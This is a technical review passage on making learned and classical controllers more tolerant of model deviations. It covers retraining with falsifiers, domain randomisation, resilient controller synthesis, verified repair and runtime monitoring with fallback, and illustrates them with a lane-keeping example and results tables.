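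Even evaluating the requirement can take a lot of computation. Ma and colleagues estimate that one New York rule about vehicles idling near schools would involve 40,000 data streams. With their faster algorithms and eight threads, they checked 80 requirements on three hours of Chicago's sensor data in 30 minutes, or about 22 seconds per requirement. At that speed, checking one requirement on 10,000 runs would take two and a half days.

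The number of parameters may be the hardest obstacle. In a network with 20 entry and exit points, a separate demand for each pair of origin and destination gives 380 parameters. CMA-ES would have to learn a covariance matrix with 72,390 separate entries from the 100 settings the budget allows. An engineer could make the search feasible by using one demand multiplier for the whole city and a few for individual districts, but the search can then miss a surge on a single route, such as traffic leaving a stadium.

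Some traffic networks have a structure that could reduce the number of settings a search must test. *Traffic Network Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2014) builds signal controllers that provably satisfy requirements in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL. It makes the method scale by using monotonicity, meaning that a change in one queue always pushes another in the same direction. If extra demand never shortened a queue, a controller that passed at one level of demand would also pass at every lower level, and a search could skip those levels. A learned controller may break this pattern, because it can switch to a better sequence of lights when demand rises and to a worse one when demand falls.

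## Making a controller more tolerant

A successful tolerance search finds a setting under which the controller fails. Zhang and colleagues suggest retraining the controller on such settings, redesigning it, or building a monitor that warns when the running system drifts towards them. Their experiments find the settings but do not test these suggestions, so the evidence on what helps comes from other research.

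### Two meanings of "more tolerant"

Redesign is easiest to follow in the constructed lane example, where the controller u = −kx has one parameter, the gain k. With nominal drift, the car meets its requirement when |1.2 − kb| ≤ 0.464, so it tolerates steering strengths b from 0.736/k to 1.664/k.

| Gain k | Tolerated steering strength | Width of the interval | Distance from b = 1 to the nearest violation |
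|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.920 to 2.080 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.736 to 1.664 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | 0.613 to 1.387 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 1.4 | 0.526 to 1.189 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Raising the gain from 0.8 to 1.2 puts the nearest violation almost five times as far away but shrinks the tolerated interval by a third, so the two measures rank the controllers in opposite orders.

The width of the interval is a poor target on its own. It equals 0.928/k, where k is the gain, so lowering the gain always increases it. Among the controllers that pass in the nominal system, the one with the widest interval has a gain of 0.736, and it fails if the steering weakens at all. The distance to the nearest violation is greatest at a gain of 1.2, which puts the nominal steering strength at the midpoint of the interval.

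A third measure, the ratio of the strongest tolerated steering to the weakest, is 2.26 at every gain. By this measure, a higher gain only shifts the tolerated interval towards weaker steering.

Distance seems the better guide when real cars have strengths close to the nominal value. But a manufacturer that uses one controller in several models, with strengths from 1 to 2, should keep the gain of 0.8, because the gain of 1.2 fails at strengths above 1.387.

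### Resilience and control effort

The higher gain also needs larger commands. The first command grows from 0.8 to 1.2, while the resilience to sideways pushes rises from 0.023 to 0.1 metres. If the steering can't deliver a command of 1.2, the real system won't get this improvement.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* shows how to compute a controller with the highest resilience. The controller has the form u = α₁x + α₂, and an optimiser chooses α₁, α₂ and the disturbance bound together. In a linear system, each future state depends linearly on the disturbances, so the worst disturbances for each limit are easy to write down. This reduces infinitely many disturbance sequences to a finite list of inequalities. However, the inequalities are polynomial in α₁ and α₂, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

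In the paper's main case, a robot starts at (0, 0.2) and moves at each step by its command plus a disturbance. It must be in one rectangle at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6, without leaving an outer boundary. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* adds a measure of effort to the same case, the largest command the controller may have to give in either direction.

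| Controller | Resilience | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Least effort, assuming no disturbance | – | 0.25 |
| Most resilient fixed schedule of commands | 0.0458 | 0.39 |
| Feedback, a compromise | 0.053 | 0.559 |
| Feedback, most resilient | 0.0686 | 1.001 |

The first two rows follow from arithmetic. The robot has to climb from a height of 0.2 to at least 1.2 in four steps, which takes at least 0.25 per step. A fixed schedule can't correct errors, so six pushes have added up by step 6. The second rectangle is 0.55 high, which leaves 0.275 on either side of its middle, or 0.0458 per push.

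Feedback corrects the errors, but going from the compromise controller to the most resilient one raises resilience by only 29% and effort by 79%.

Both papers treat linear and polynomial controllers, not neural networks. For nonlinear systems, the papers sample disturbance sequences instead of covering all of them, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

### Training across many systems

Domain randomisation is the usual way to make a learned controller less sensitive to the simulator. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes it as sampling parameter values near the nominal ones during training, so that the policy depends less on any particular value. The learner maximises its average reward over the samples. Robust reinforcement learning instead maximises the reward in the worst case, often by training a second learner,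 the adversary, to lower the first one's reward.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that too broad a range of parameters can include tasks no policy can solve, which makes training noisier and the policy worse. Even when training succeeds, the policy may be overcautious. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that more randomisation made racing policies more robust but limited their performance. One remedy is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves.

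Both methods optimise reward, so neither guarantees that the controller satisfies an STL requirement. Suppose the controller in the lane example is trained on three equally likely steering strengths, with a reward at each step of −(|x| + |u|), which penalises both distance from the middle and steering effort. The table shows the total reward over steps 0 to 10, with the robustness value ρ in brackets.

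| Gain | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −4.00 (−0.025) | −2.50 (0.092) | −2.22 (0.099) | −2.91 |
| 1.2 | −3.44 (0.053) | −2.20 (0.100) | −3.44 (0.053) | −3.03 |

Domain randomisation selects the gain of 1.0 because it has the better average. That gain breaks the requirement when the steering is weak, but its good result with strong steering raises the average enough to offset the failure.

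Robust training would choose the gain of 1.2, whose worst total is −3.44, and in this case that controller passes at all three strengths. The total alone doesn't show that it passes, because a gain of 0.7 in the nominal system gets a slightly better total, −3.40, but leaves the car 12.5 centimetres from the middle at step 3, beyond the limit of 10.

Theory about domain randomisation has the same limitation. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a proven bound on how much performance a policy can lose between simulation and reality. The bound grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators, and it limits lost reward rather than ρ. The same paper studies a version of domain randomisation that first fits the sampling distribution to data from the real system. The 2026 cart-pole paper notes that all the bounds its authors know of require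 a finite set of actions, so they do not apply to a continuous steering angle.

Adding a safety constraint to the training doesn't fully solve the problem either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which domain randomisation always selects the more rewarding action, which exceeds the cost budget in the real system however closely every simulator matches it. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that close simulators don't guarantee that a policy trained with domain randomisation is safe.

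### A falsifier as the adversary

Wang and colleagues argue that an adversary that minimises reward finds situations where the reward stays low, which are not necessarily dangerous. In 2020 they replaced the adversary with a falsifier, which searches directly for a violation and needs no reward of its own.

The car first trained for 200,000 steps without an adversary, because an adversary that interfered too early slowed the learning. The falsifier then ran once every ten training rounds. Each time, it produced ten behaviour patterns for the car ahead that made the current policy crash or drive backwards, and training continued on patterns picked at random from these. The car ahead always started at least a safe distance away, so that the task could be solved.

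The requirement was □(no collision ∧ no reversing), written in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. In the first of two tasks, braking assistance, the car received a reward of −1 for a collision or for reversing, and 0 otherwise. In the second, adaptive cruise control, it also lost reward for following too closely or driving more slowly than the car ahead.

Wang and colleagues trained ten policies per method and tested them on 28,037 recorded drives from German motorways and the same number of random ones. The table gives the average share of runs that ended in a collision.

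| Task and test traffic | No adversary | Learned adversary | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, recorded | 4.59% | 2.70% | 0.015% |
| Braking, random | 6.05% | 3.59% | 0.025% |
| Cruise control, recorded | 0.24% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Cruise control, random | 0.33% | 0.26% | 0 |

The improvement is large, and it appears in traffic that the falsifier did not choose. However, the braking task does not reward progress, so a car that stops and stays put gets a perfect score. The cruise-control result is better evidence, since driving too slowly lowers the reward in that task.

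Even 0.015% is about four collisions per policy, which would count as failure under strict satisfaction. The zeros show only that collisions are rare in such traffic. Wang and colleagues did not use falsified scenarios for the final test because, they argued, any policy is bound to score badly in them. That is a fair reason when comparing rewards, but the test doesn't show whether a new search would have found a collision.

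The falsifier also varied only the other car's behaviour. The same loop could vary tyre grip or mass, but these experiments don't test that.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to ships and to requirements with deadlines. Under the collision regulations, a vessel that must give way has to change course noticeably within a set time once a risk of collision persists. A run with no such encounter satisfies this rule trivially, so a search guided by ρ alone could waste effort on such runs. The paper's search first steers the other vessel into an encounter and only then tries to make the learner break the rule. The other vessel must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the learner's fault.

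New counterexamples enter a pool of training scenarios, and the oldest ones drop out. Müller and colleagues report that controllers trained with falsification comply with the rules more consistently than those trained without it.

### Whether retraining only moves the boundary

A common objection to retraining is that it repairs the failure an engineer has found and creates another somewhere else. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) applies this objection to retraining in general, because retraining changes the policy everywhere and not just where it failed.

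The lane example shows this. Suppose a search finds the violation at b = 0.9 and retraining raises the gain from 0.8 to 1.2. The car now passes at 0.9 but fails at 1.5, where it used to pass. Whether this is an improvement depends on the range of strengths considered. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the share that fails drops from 42% to 23%, but between 0.5 and 2.5 it rises from 42% to 61%.

Replaying the old counterexamples isn't enough to show that a retrained controller is more tolerant, because it responds differently and another disturbance may now be the worst one. The engineer has to search the whole range of interest again. A search limited to deviations within 0.3 of nominal would find nothing wrong with the retrained car.

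A fresh search can prove that the new controller still has a violation, but not that the controller has improved. For example, the nearest violation found might be at 0.16 before retraining and 0.25 afterwards, but both figures are upper bounds, so the true distance could have decreased. A policy trained against one falsifier may also have learned to avoid only the failures that this falsifier tends to find, so it makes sense to use a different search method for the final test.

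To make the comparison more convincing, an engineer can give both controllers the same search budget, run several searches on each, and test every violating setting found for one on the other. The engineer can also compare how many randomly drawn settings fail under each controller. Because training is random, a single retrained policy may perform better by chance.

Another option is to measure the probability of violation before and after further training. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) do this in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, and also use the measurement to decide what to train on. They use 1,000 runs to construct two boundaries in the state space, a strict one around states that seem safe and a more lenient one outside it. A neural network generates states between the two, where the policy's safety is uncertain. The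 method then finds starting points that lead to such states and continues training from there.

The next table shows lower and upper bounds on the probability of violation for a four-legged walking robot (Ant) and the cart-pole. The last three columns show the bounds after equal amounts of extra training.

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Adversarial curriculum | Generated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
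| Ant | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–24% | 9–18% |
| Cart-pole | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–19% | 10–15% |

The upper bounds fell by more than half, and more training alone did not achieve this. The advantage over the adversarial curriculum, which makes the disturbances harder in stages, is much smaller. The policy may still fail in 15% of runs, which is far from safe. Prashant and Easwaran assume that runs in deployment follow the same distribution as runs in training, so the bounds would no longer hold if the system's parameters changed.

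Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining. Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. When a reachability proof fails, the method looks for other actions that would keep the system safe. Often the mistake was made earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time. If no action helps, the method moves back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer.

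Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO has to find a compatible set of changes. It then repeats the proof from the earliest step that the changes affect. The controller is unchanged outside the repaired cells. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates and that any controller it certifies is safe. They used it to repair controllers for cruise control, docking and a car.

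This answers the objection for a fixed set of equations, but not for an ordinary neural network in a black-box simulator. A repair that covered a range of deviations would need reachable sets large enough to include the runs under all of them. ReachECO may also stop without finding an answer.

### Monitoring and falling back

An engineer can also leave the controller unchanged and monitor the system while it runs. The monitor estimates the system's parameters, compares them with the known violating region, and switches to a fallback controller before they reach it. Because the nearest violation found gives only an upper bound on the controller's tolerance, the monitor has to switch well before that point.

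In the lane example with the gain of 0.8, a monitor can estimate c = a − 0.8b by dividing each position by the previous one. This estimate doesn't distinguish stronger drift from weaker steering, but the difference doesn't matter because the requirement depends only on c.

Suppose the monitor switches to the gain of 1.2 for the rest of the run if the first step gives a c above 0.43. Without noise and with nominal drift, the car then tolerates a steering loss of 32% instead of 8%. It still tolerates a doubling of steering strength, because stronger steering lowers c and so never triggers the alarm. The tolerated interval, 0.676 to 2.080, is wider than either gain achieves alone, so switching avoids much of the conflict between the two measures of tolerance.

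The monitor needs to account for the direction of the drift. If it reacted to any departure from the nominal c, it would also switch to the higher gain when the steering had doubled in strength. This would make c equal to −1.2, and the car would swing further from the middle at every step.

Noise limits what the monitor can detect. With random pushes of about 1 centimetre, the estimate is good when the car is a metre from the middle but useless when it is a centimetre away, because a typical push is then as large as that distance. If the car has been driving smoothly, the monitor may therefore not detect that its steering has weakened until the car has to make a large correction.

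A controller can adapt to the system it runs on instead of falling back permanently. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) takes a policy trained on randomised dynamics and continues training it on the real robot, while trying to limit unsafe actions and preserve the policy's original general skills.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when such a learner must hand over to a cautious policy trained beforehand, for instance in a simulator with different dynamics. Before each action, the rule adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes that action and the cautious policy then takes over. The learner may act if the sum is below the safety budget; otherwise, the cautious policy acts.

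In a test of the method, a remote-controlled racing car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car ended up with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within its safety budget throughout training in all five repetitions. However, like other limits on expected total cost, the budget can permit an occasional violation.

The proof also assumes that the cautious policy is safe on the real system. A fallback therefore needs its own tolerance analysis, including for the deviations that would trigger the switch.
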